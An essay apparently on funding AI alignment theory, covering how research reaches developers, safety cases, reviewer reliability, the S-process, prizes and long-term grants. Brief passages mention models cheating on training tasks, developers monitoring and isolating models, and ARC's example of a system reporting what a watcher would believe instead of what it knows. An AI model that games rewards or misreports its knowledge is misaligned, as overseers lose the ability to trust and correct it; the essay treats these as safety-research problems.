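The average time that successful ideas took to be adopted also leaves out ideas that failed and those that will succeed later. An idea from 2018 that developers had adopted by 2026 took at most eight years, so any list of adopted ideas from 2018 will make the process look quick.

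In medicine, *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) traced 101 papers from 1979 to 1983 in which researchers had promised a new treatment or way of preventing disease. By late 2002, 27 of the findings had led to a published randomised trial and five to a licensed treatment, and only one of those five was in wide use. Most of the findings had not led to a licensed treatment, so the delay between discovery and use could not be measured for them.

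A later study, *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2008), worked backwards from 32 treatments that prominent clinical studies had reported as effective. The median time from the earliest discovery to the first such study was 24 years. Because the sample included only treatments reported as effective, this figure doesn't show how often basic research pays off. The earlier study suggests that it usually doesn't within two decades.

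People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. Balas and Boren (2000) counted from when researchers submit a finished study to a journal to when doctors use the result. A 2008 British report on heart disease research also estimated 17 years, but it counted from when funders spent the money to when patients benefited. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of such delays and found that few were comparable.

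A funder who uses the earlier model of delay should count adoption time only from when researchers have a usable result, because starting from the original discovery would count the research years twice.

### How the ideas travel

Open publication is the cheapest channel and the only one that reaches every developer at once. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could also help someone do harm. But readers must take all the later steps themselves, and a busy engineer may never open a proof about idealised debaters.

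A researcher who joins a developer brings knowledge that papers leave out, such as which assumptions matter and which experiments have failed. Jonah Brown-Cohen, for example, helped develop prover-estimator debate and was on the DeepMind team that trained a model through debate. But other developers may learn nothing, and the researcher's former institute loses a theorist.

Shared tools reduce the work for everyone. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, could test singular learning theory without a developer's permission because EleutherAI had published copies of Pythia from throughout its training. Timaeus has also released software for estimating the learning coefficient. Sharing tools works well for measurements that others can run, but agent foundations has few results that could be turned into software.

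Outsiders with access to frontier models can run the large-scale test themselves if the developer is satisfied with their security, but they can't make the developer adopt what they find.

Regulation can put pressure on developers that have no interest in the research. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices meet this law and the European Union's code of practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. But the law mainly requires disclosure, so a developer can comply by describing its tests and doesn't need a theoretical guarantee.

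### Will safety cases create demand for theory?

A stricter rule would require developers to show that a system is safe before going ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something close to this, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration, because it is harder to make rigorous arguments about AI than about aircraft or nuclear power.

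Safety cases normally concern deployment, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI would ask for them earlier, during training. This should suit theorists, since debate and singular learning theory are both largely about what happens in training.

The proposed evidence is mostly practical. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, contain their models securely and monitor what the models do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. In the review process Bu Shuqing describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and any one of the senior reviewers can veto the training run. Auditors also get enough access to check the claims.

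Debate fits these guidelines best, because it reduces the kind of cheating that OpenAI wants to stop rewarding, but it would have to compete with the remedies OpenAI already suggests, such as AI agents that repair flawed training tasks. Under the guidelines, monitors should reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour. Heuristic arguments could add estimates of rare failures, which might cover some that nobody has seen. Agent foundations has no clear place in the guidelines.

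By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment during research, so the company depends heavily on isolating its models. A developer that trusts this isolation has less immediate need for a proof of alignment.

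Developers also want evidence quickly. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company won't delay an expensive run for five years to get a theorem. If safety cases create demand for theory, most of that demand will be for theory that has already been funded.

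Whether they create much demand depends on who can reject a weak argument. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the reviewers with a veto are its own executives, who want good models as well as safe ones. A common standard could be tougher, and would stop a careful company from losing ground to a careless one. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They left open how to enforce this, and wanted the criteria for the first level to focus on whether people can monitor the models. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also mentions a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a joint standards body by early 2027. If such a body refused to accept testing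 alone, developers would have a strong reason to pay for guarantees, but neither proposal goes that far.

RESI expects developers to want the results out of self-interest. Safety concerns already delay the release of frontier models, so a method that gives more assurance without making a model less useful could save a company money. This is plausible for problems that delay releases, but less so for dangers that current tests don't reveal.

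### Has a theory nonprofit changed frontier AI?

Resolution's founders claim that no theory nonprofit has yet done so. The claim helps justify a large new organisation, so they have an interest in making it, but counterexamples are hard to find.

OpenAI comes closest to being a nonprofit theory institute whose work changed how developers train models. It was still a nonprofit when its researchers helped write the 2017 paper on human preferences, but it was not a theory institute, and it had investors by the time it put the method into a product. The Alignment Research Center's testing team, now METR, has influenced how developers evaluate models, though through experiments rather than the centre's theory. MIRI indirectly helped create a developer, because DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that MIRI organised, but this did not change how anyone trains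 a network. Timaeus's work on billion-parameter models is impressive for a small nonprofit, but those models are still smaller than the ones at the frontier.

The claim is therefore probably right as far as the public record goes. But developers keep many of their training methods secret, so one of them may have used an outside theorist's idea without saying so.

Small size may not be why these nonprofits failed. Several have had little time, since ARC began in 2021 and the practical estimate of the learning coefficient dates from 2023. Debate's inventors worked at OpenAI, and two of them had just helped invent the preference method. The preference method was in a commercial product within five years, while debate has no known use in one after eight. Debate needed models that could argue well and judges that those models couldn't easily fool, and its inventors could not get either in 2018,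 even inside a developer. Resolution's size may help it run large tests sooner, but some of its theories may still have to wait for better models or for a missing proof.

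## Choosing and judging research before it pays off

A funder who paid for the early theory of debate would have had to decide several times in the past eight years whether to continue funding it. Funders base such decisions on what they can observe before they know whether the research works, mainly papers, citations, favourable expert opinion, demonstrations and early adoption. These tend to accompany progress, but each can also increase without it.

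### What the usual measures miss

Papers are the easiest research output to count. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute's grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops. These figures show that the grantees were active, but not whether their papers answered questions that matter. Counting papers also rewards a team for splitting one result into three papers.

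Open Philanthropy (2017), now called Coefficient Giving, put $1,186,000 into the same grants and reviewed them after a year and a half. That is enough time to see whether a team has published, but rarely enough to judge whether a theory was worth developing.

Citation counts depend heavily on the size of a field. If only 15 people work on a problem in agent foundations, even an excellent paper will get few citations, while a mediocre chatbot benchmark may get hundreds because everyone who runs it has to cite it. Experts can correct for this, but they are best at judging whether a result is new, difficult and correct, and a theorem can be all three without being relevant to safety.

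Demonstrations persuade people who can't follow the mathematics, but researchers naturally choose a setting where the method works. The original debate experiment, which used handwritten digits, was a fair illustration of the idea but weak evidence that debate would work on questions such as whether a piece of software is safe.

Adoption is closest to what funders want, but it can still mislead them. For example, the wide adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback did little to show how people could supervise systems that know more than they do, because the method relies on people to tell good answers from bad ones.

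### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried unusually hard to directly judge theoretical research that would take years to pay off. It was considering a grant to MIRI, which then worked mainly on agent foundations, and had found few people outside MIRI who were clearly qualified to assess the work. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and preferred results by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

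Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. A person who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π might reasonably give a 10% chance that it is 5, but standard probability theory allows only 0% or 100%, because the digit follows from the definition of π. The other result was about systems that reason about programs like themselves, such as software that has to check a new version of itself before installing it.

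Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews, two for each paper except the one on self-reference, for which Open Philanthropy found only one suitable reviewer. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

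Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the scale, described in words, that outside reviewers used to judge difficulty. It ran from progress that a graduate student could match in about a month to progress that only a few people in the field could match in six months. The advisers had to say whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI, how far it went towards overcoming it, and how promising the work was compared with other approaches.

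*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes the forecasts Soares made as MIRI's director before the reviews began. He gave each paper a probability of a "good", "meh" or "bad" reception.

| Result | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (self-reference) | 10% | Impressive; about 20 people in the world had the background to start it |
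| "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | One liked the general area but not the problems chosen; another was "not extremely impressed" |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; another thought it added very little |
| Logical induction | No forecast | No outside review in 2016 |

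Even the paper on self-reference did not convince the advisers that the work would make AI safer. One thought it about as promising as other safety research he had seen, and another thought it less promising than usual, because he expected future AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This doubt looks stronger now, since deep learning has produced all of today's frontier models.

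Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered and, because of the review, rejected a grant of about $1.5m a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for making a grant at all. Its assessment might be wrong, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had drawn attention early to the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and brought an unusual perspective to a small field. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a great deal of time on the review. Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year, but not to continue funding two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

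Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a renewal of $3.75m over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the previous grant. Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who cared about safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on its advisers' opinions taken together.

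Much of the change therefore came from one person's opinion of the result that no outside reviewer had seen in 2016.

### How much should a funder learn from reviewers?

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was true, an unimpressed review was only weak evidence that MIRI had made no progress. Suppose a funder gives a team a 50% chance of having made progress. If reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of teams that have made progress and 90% of teams that haven't, an unimpressed review should lower the funder's estimate only to 47%, while an enthusiastic one should raise it to 67%.

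These numbers are invented, but they show why a funder could reasonably give more weight to one enthusiast than to several lukewarm reviewers. The reasoning fails if the funder keeps asking new reviewers until one is enthusiastic. With the same numbers and 20 independent reviewers, a team that has made no progress has an 88% chance of getting at least one enthusiast.

People also disagree about whether difficulty is a good sign. In comments that Soares published, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that progress in safety theory mostly means stating a problem clearly. He expected the ideas that people eventually use to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that". He thought a complicated proof often meant that MIRI was still confused about the subject.

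Yudkowsky's argument is plausible, since many important definitions look obvious once someone has written them down. But a funder can't act on it without another way to tell a simple insight from a trivial one. Soares conceded that MIRI found it very hard to explain the mathematical intuitions behind its choice of problems, and hoped that people could judge those intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to. That is reasonable, but the funder would have to pay for several years of work before having much to judge.

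Funders also have reason to be cautious about grant reviewers' scores. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health by having 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications for cancer research. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should affect the score.

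The study probably makes review look worse than it is, because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Reviewers might agree much more about which applications are hopeless. But a funder with far more good applicants than it can support has to choose among good applications, which is the kind of choice Pier and colleagues tested.

More reviewers would make scores more reliable. If the scores of any two reviewers had a correlation of 0.2, the average scores from two separate pairs would have a correlation of about 0.33. Raising this to 0.8 would take 16 reviewers on each panel. A funder may not be able to find that many. Open Philanthropy found one outside reviewer for MIRI's best-received paper.

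Averaging reviewers' scores does not remove biases that the reviewers share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment at a medical school in which they randomly assigned 150 short research proposals to 142 evaluators, who didn't know who had written them. They measured novelty by how far each proposal combined topics that earlier papers had not combined. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The second result suggests that specialists notice more faults.

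Both patterns would hurt agent foundations, where proposals are unusual and the few qualified reviewers work on closely related problems. But the experiment did not test which proposals would have succeeded, so some of the novel ones may have deserved their low scores.

AI systems could provide more reviews cheaply. *Just Ask the Model* reports meaningful agreement between leading AI models and expert reviewers of social science papers, though the experts also disagreed substantially with one another. It suggests using the models as supplementary raters. A model that imitates typical reviewers might reproduce their dislike of novelty, and a funder that used one model for every application would apply the same bias to all of them.

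### What can $10m do in two years?

The wording of a question can put slow work at a disadvantage before anyone answers it. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers and received ratings from 53, who were encouraged to rate only areas they knew. For each area, respondents used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements:

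- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10bn in damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10m of extra money over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score. They ranked the 76 areas that had received enough ratings.

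| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities of larger models | 5.00 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 | 4.25 | 9 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 | 3.29 | 50 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 76 |

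Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows, received the same importance rating as quantifying cyber threats. It ranked 30 places lower entirely because of the tractability question, which asked about $10m and two years. An expert answering honestly would have to give a low tractability rating to a theoretical project that needs seven years and will have nothing measurable to show before year five, even if it would be the best use of the money.

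O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage such work. They chose these definitions to help funders with near-term decisions, and separately listed areas that are important but less tractable, including eliciting latent knowledge. Even so, their recommendations cover only five years. For the first two years, they suggest tests of dangerous abilities, oversight tools and testbeds for groups of AI agents. For the next three, they suggest mainly cybersecurity and infrastructure.

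The question does not explain all of theory's low ranking. Eleven respondents also gave embedded agency, part of agent foundations, a modest rating for importance. Even with a tractability rating of 4.25, it would have come only about 28th. Respondents saw even less value in general theory of how networks learn. The lowest-ranked area is close to singular learning theory, as is developmental interpretability, which applies that theory to the stages of training.

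Also, only three people rated the importance of the top area, and only three rated the bottom one. A better survey for long-horizon work would ask experts separately how valuable a solution would be, how likely researchers are to find one and how many years they would need. Each funder could then apply its own AI timelines instead of relying on a score with a built-in two-year limit.

### Averages, enthusiasts and the S-process

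A funder also has to decide how to combine its advisers' opinions. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, has used a simple average of its managers' scores. One manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. At one point the fund approved applications that averaged more than 2.9. Averaging favours projects that nobody dislikes. A project scored 3, 3 and 3 would be funded under that rule, while one scored 5, 5 and −2 would average 2.67 and be rejected.

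The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, designed its S-process to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each adviser, called a recommender, studies the applications. For every organisation, the recommender states how valuable the next dollar would be after the organisation has received any given amount.
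2. The recommenders discuss their views and revise these values.
3. The donor states, in the same way, how valuable it is to let each recommender direct the next dollar.
4. Software divides the budget in small steps. At each step it chooses the recommender whom the donor values most at that point, and gives the money to the organisation that this recommender values most. It takes account of what every organisation has already received.
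5. The donor looks at the result and can adjust it before making the grants.

Suppose a donor has $400,000 and trusts two recommenders equally, so the recommenders take turns directing $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much each recommender values the first and second $100,000 given to an organisation.

| Organisation | Recommender A: first, second | Recommender B: first, second |
|---|---|---|
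| Theory group | 8, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Testing group | 3, 2 | 10, 7 |
| Training programme | 4, 3 | 8, 6 |

A gives the first $100,000 to the theory group, which is worth 8 to her, and B gives $100,000 to the testing group, which is worth 10 to him. A then gives the theory group a second $100,000, because that is worth 7 to her and nothing else is worth more than 4. B gives $100,000 to the training programme, which is worth 8 to him, because a second $100,000 for the testing group is worth only 7. The theory group ends up with $200,000, and the testing group and training programme with $100,000 each.

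If the donor had averaged the two recommenders' values, the theory group would have received nothing. Its first $100,000 has an average value of 4, while the first and second $100,000 for each of the other organisations both have average values of at least 4.5.

A recommender can't get more money for a favourite by exaggerating. If A multiplied all her values by ten, her choices would stay the same, though her values would outweigh B's if the two sets were averaged. But recommenders can gain by understating how much they like a project. If A and B both like the training programme, each would prefer the other to pay for it, so each has a reason to give it a low value.

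The S-process suits unusual theory better than a committee vote does, because one convinced recommender is enough to get the work funded. That recommender may still be wrong, and the process doesn't help if the donor chooses only recommenders who see no value in theory. An ARPA-style programme director can also back a project that everyone else dislikes, but the S-process gives a theory group several potential backers instead of one.

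### Prizes and payment after the fact

A funder that can't tell in advance which ideas will work could wait and pay for the ones that do. In January 2022, ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge. ARC illustrated the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the security camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone while a person watching the camera sees nothing wrong. Training the system by rewarding answers that look right to people may teach it to report what that person would believe.

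Entrants had to propose a way of training the system to report what it knows, and ARC looked for a situation in which the proposal would fail. It received 197 proposals in about six weeks. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

ARC paid for promising ideas within months, before anyone had solved the problem. This still relied on expert judgement, but the experts judged finished proposals instead of plans. The entrants funded the work themselves. If the average entry took one week from someone who could earn $150,000 a year, they put in about $570,000 worth of time and received $274,000, with 141 of the proposals earning nothing.

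Funders can also reward finished work that wasn't done for a prize. When Open Philanthropy announced the winners of its 2023 essay contest about AI risk, it gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report the institute had already published. Open Philanthropy could judge the finished report, but the institute had to find the money to produce it first.

For research that takes years, the cost of waiting is much larger. Suppose a theorist costs $150,000 a year for five years and has a 20% chance of success. Grants would cost $750,000. If an investor instead pays the theorist at the start of each year, collects a prize if the research succeeds, and wants an expected return of 10% a year, the prize would have to be about $5m. With a 20% chance of paying it, the funder's expected cost is about $1m, a third more than the grants. The funder pays nothing if the research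 fails, but it has to keep $5m available and make people believe that it will pay.

Researchers may have good reason to doubt that a promised prize will be paid. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced large prizes for arguments about AI risk. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund never awarded them. Open Philanthropy's contest the next year was partly a replacement.

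Without an investor, researchers competing for a prize have to support themselves or rely on an employer until it is awarded. Professors can compete for a distant prize because a university pays their salaries, but an independent theorist with no savings can't, however good the idea is. Prizes therefore work best for problems that ARC could describe in a report and entrants could work on in a few weeks. They are a poor substitute for salaries in agent foundations, where researchers might spend years deciding what the problem is.

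### Are the grantmakers qualified?

Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. In 2025, the head of an AI policy nonprofit checked the careers of these grantmakers at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Most had learned the job within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He argued that they had few chances to learn from their mistakes, because nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe. He wanted funders to hire experienced grantmakers, publish point-based scoring criteria and explain in writing any decision that went against the scores.

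All five funders had recently turned down his organisation, and his main complaint was that they gave too much to research and too little to political advocacy. But his point about feedback applies even more to theory, where results take longer to appear.

One grantmaker said formal criteria would encourage applicants to do things just to score points, such as holding many useless meetings with politicians. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund deliberately chose people with different principles, so it had no common criteria to publish. Another grantmaker once hoped to estimate how much each project reduced the chance of catastrophe, but came to think such estimates were too difficult to rely on.

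People also disagree about which skills are scarce. Those who favour hiring from outside argue that an experienced grantmaker could learn about AI safety faster than a safety researcher could learn to make grants. Others reply that technical knowledge matters more when a funder has to invent projects and find people to run them. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a forum post from July 2026, contrasts this more active role with "passive grantmaking", in which funders only evaluate the proposals they receive.

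For slow theory, both sides are partly right. Someone from a traditional foundation could improve budgets, conflict-of-interest rules and feedback to applicants, but probably couldn't tell whether a new definition of an agent is any good. Formal criteria wouldn't settle that either, since the NIH has detailed criteria and the reviewers in Pier's study still disagreed. The best argument for publishing criteria is that outsiders can then see when a rule excludes slow work. O'Brien and colleagues' survey states its two-year limit, so critics can object to it, which they couldn't do if a grantmaker applied the same limit without mentioning it.

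### Better signs for theory

**Checked proofs** are the most reliable sign that a theorist has done what they claim. One outside reviewer found gaps in MIRI's paper on unbounded delays but suspected they could be repaired with considerable effort, and MIRI later published clarifications. If MIRI had written the proof in Lean, a computer could have checked whether it was valid. That would not have resolved another reviewer's objection, which was that the paper's setting was too general to be useful. As AI systems get better at proving theorems, the number of checked proofs will also become a poorer measure of a team's insight.

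**Impossibility results** can save other researchers years of work by showing that nobody can meet a set of requirements. They are also easier for outsiders to value, because they rule something out. But a small change to the requirements may remove the obstacle. For example, Gödel's incompleteness theorems seem to prevent a program from fully trusting an updated version that reasons in the same way. MIRI's paper on self-reference gets round this by adding a series of stronger assumptions, each of which lets the program trust one more generation of updates. A funder should therefore ask how much a requirement would have to change before the result no longer applied.

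**Predictions tested by experiment** show whether a theory describes real systems, provided researchers write the prediction down first and compare it with a simpler method. The comparison matters because, for example, part of the signal Ji and colleagues found during training came from a measure that doesn't need singular learning theory. Agent foundations is the hardest of the four lines to test this way.

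**Problems solved for outsiders** are good evidence because the team didn't choose the question. Since the 1990s, game theorists had wanted to know how players could learn to predict each other when all of them are learning at once. Every player has to start by giving some probability to what the others will actually do, a condition called a "grain of truth". In 2016 Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers described a large class of strategies that meets this condition. Soares gave their paper at least a 40% chance of a "good" outside review, well above any paper in the table, but Open Philanthropy did not review it. A good review would have shown that MIRI's tools could solve a problem other people cared about, though the advisers could still have doubted that the tools would make AI safer.

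**Openly reporting abandoned lines of research** shows that a team can recognise failure and saves others from repeating it. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested that an AI system could avoid the problem of self-reference by improving one part of itself at a time. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. The adviser might not have needed to raise the idea if he could have read why it failed. A team could inflate this measure too, by announcing the end of projects it had hardly started, so a funder should ask for an explanation detailed enough for another team to check.

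## How long money is promised and who promises it

Researchers can admit more easily that an idea has failed if next year's salaries don't depend on its success. The length of a grant also affects which ideas they try. A theorist with money for one year will probably choose a problem that can produce a paper in nine months, while one with money for seven years can start by asking whether the field is using the right definitions. But a long promise only helps if the donor can keep it, and many AI safety organisations rely on the same few donors.

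### Paying people to take risks

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, used a simple model to work out how to reward people for trying something new. A worker chooses a method in each of two periods. The familiar method succeeds with a known probability *p*. The new method's estimated chance of success starts at *q*, which is lower than *p*, but one success raises the estimate to *s*, which is higher than *p*.

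Suppose the worker tries the new method in the first period, keeps it if it succeeds, and otherwise goes back to the familiar one. The expected number of successes is:

*q* + *qs* + (1 − *q*)*p*

The familiar method alone would give 2*p*. If *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, the new method is worth trying whenever *q* is above about 0.38, even though it may well fail. Manso pointed out that people can accept a bigger sacrifice when they have more periods to use what they learn. The table extends the example to longer time spans, still with only one attempt before the worker gives up on the new method.

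| Periods the worker can count on | Lowest *q* at which the new method is worth trying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

This assumes that the worker wants successes as much as the funder does. In practice, workers may avoid effort or worry about their own pay, and ordinary performance pay then pushes them towards the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed early. Manso showed that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for late success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails, because an early success may only mean that the worker chose the familiar method.

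The funder also has to commit in advance to keep paying, since it may want to stop after an early failure. The threat of dismissal discourages laziness, but it also discourages new methods, so it could either increase or reduce exploration overall. Manso gave academic tenure as an example of an arrangement that encourages exploration by protecting people when they fail, in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2008).

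He also found that timely feedback is essential, because people who can't tell how a new idea is going don't know when to drop it. This weakens the argument for applying his model to agent foundations, where researchers may wait years for a reliable sign that they chose the wrong definition.

### A lemonade stand and a laboratory

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory with 379 people. Each participant in the main experiment ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best strategy was to move to the school district and sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade, but people who moved without changing the recipe and price did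 badly at first.

| How participants earned money | Share who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 80% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods, but the game ended early if profits were low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ended early | 65% |

People on a fixed wage explored a lot, but less systematically than people paid based on the last 10 periods. Only 55% of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of the other group. A long grant with no serious review at the end resembles the fixed wage, so long grants may work better when researchers expect someone to examine the results eventually. The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit of paying people for later results, and compensation for termination restored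 a good part of it.

Ederer and Manso's experiment is clear evidence about cause and effect because they varied the pay and kept the task the same. But a session lasted about an hour, and the computer reported profits after every period. A better location also definitely existed, whereas theorists looking for a definition of agency can't be sure that a useful one exists.

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, which aimed to change chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that without good data in time, his funding would have ended abruptly.

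Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison between NIH funding and the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project. HHMI usually appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction, and gave them detailed feedback from leading researchers. If it didn't renew an appointment, it kept paying for two more years while the scientist looked for other funding.

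HHMI was lenient at the first review, ending 15.5% of appointments, and scientists with better publication records were no more likely to have their appointments renewed. At the second review, it ended 28% of the remaining appointments, and scientists with better publication records were more likely to be renewed. This is close to the optimal policy in Manso's model.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on the NIH. They removed people who had no plausible counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding and other characteristics made an HHMI appointment seem more likely, and compared how each group's output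 changed.

| Type of paper | HHMI investigators compared with similar scientists |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the most cited 5% in the life sciences | 55% more |
| Among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Less cited than the scientist's own least successful earlier paper | 35% more |

The figure for the least successful papers comes from a simpler comparison between the groups after appointment. It matters because if HHMI had merely picked rising stars, they probably would not have produced more failures too. HHMI investigators also moved to newer topics and repeated fewer of their old ones.

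The difference in output took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after appointment, the two groups did about equally well, so a funder that reviewed the programme in year three might have cancelled it.

Azoulay and colleagues could not assign scientists to HHMI at random, and its selectors may have recognised people who were about to take bigger risks anyway. HHMI also provided generous budgets, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, so some of the extra output may come from extra money. Even if the programme caused the whole difference, the study can't separate the effect of longer appointments from the effects of freedom, feedback and a lenient first review.

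### Why alignment theorists may respond differently

HHMI chose scientists who already ran laboratories and had usually published an important paper of their own. They had tenure or were on track for it, so they would not necessarily have lost their jobs if they had lost the appointment. Many alignment theorists, by contrast, work for nonprofits on short contracts.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors, which suggests that job security matters. Longer grants and larger grants both made researchers care slightly less about speed. Researchers were very reluctant to give up money for more time. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably affects who applies more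 than how winners behave.

What researchers say about an imaginary grant may differ from what they would do with a real one, and the HHMI results suggest larger effects. But the two studies are compatible if long funding works best for people who already have secure jobs. In that case, a five-year grant to a nonprofit does little for a theorist it employs one year at a time. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had generous donors and still offered contracts of two or three years. A funder who wants theorists to take risks should ask how much of the grant's length the employer will pass on to them in their contracts.

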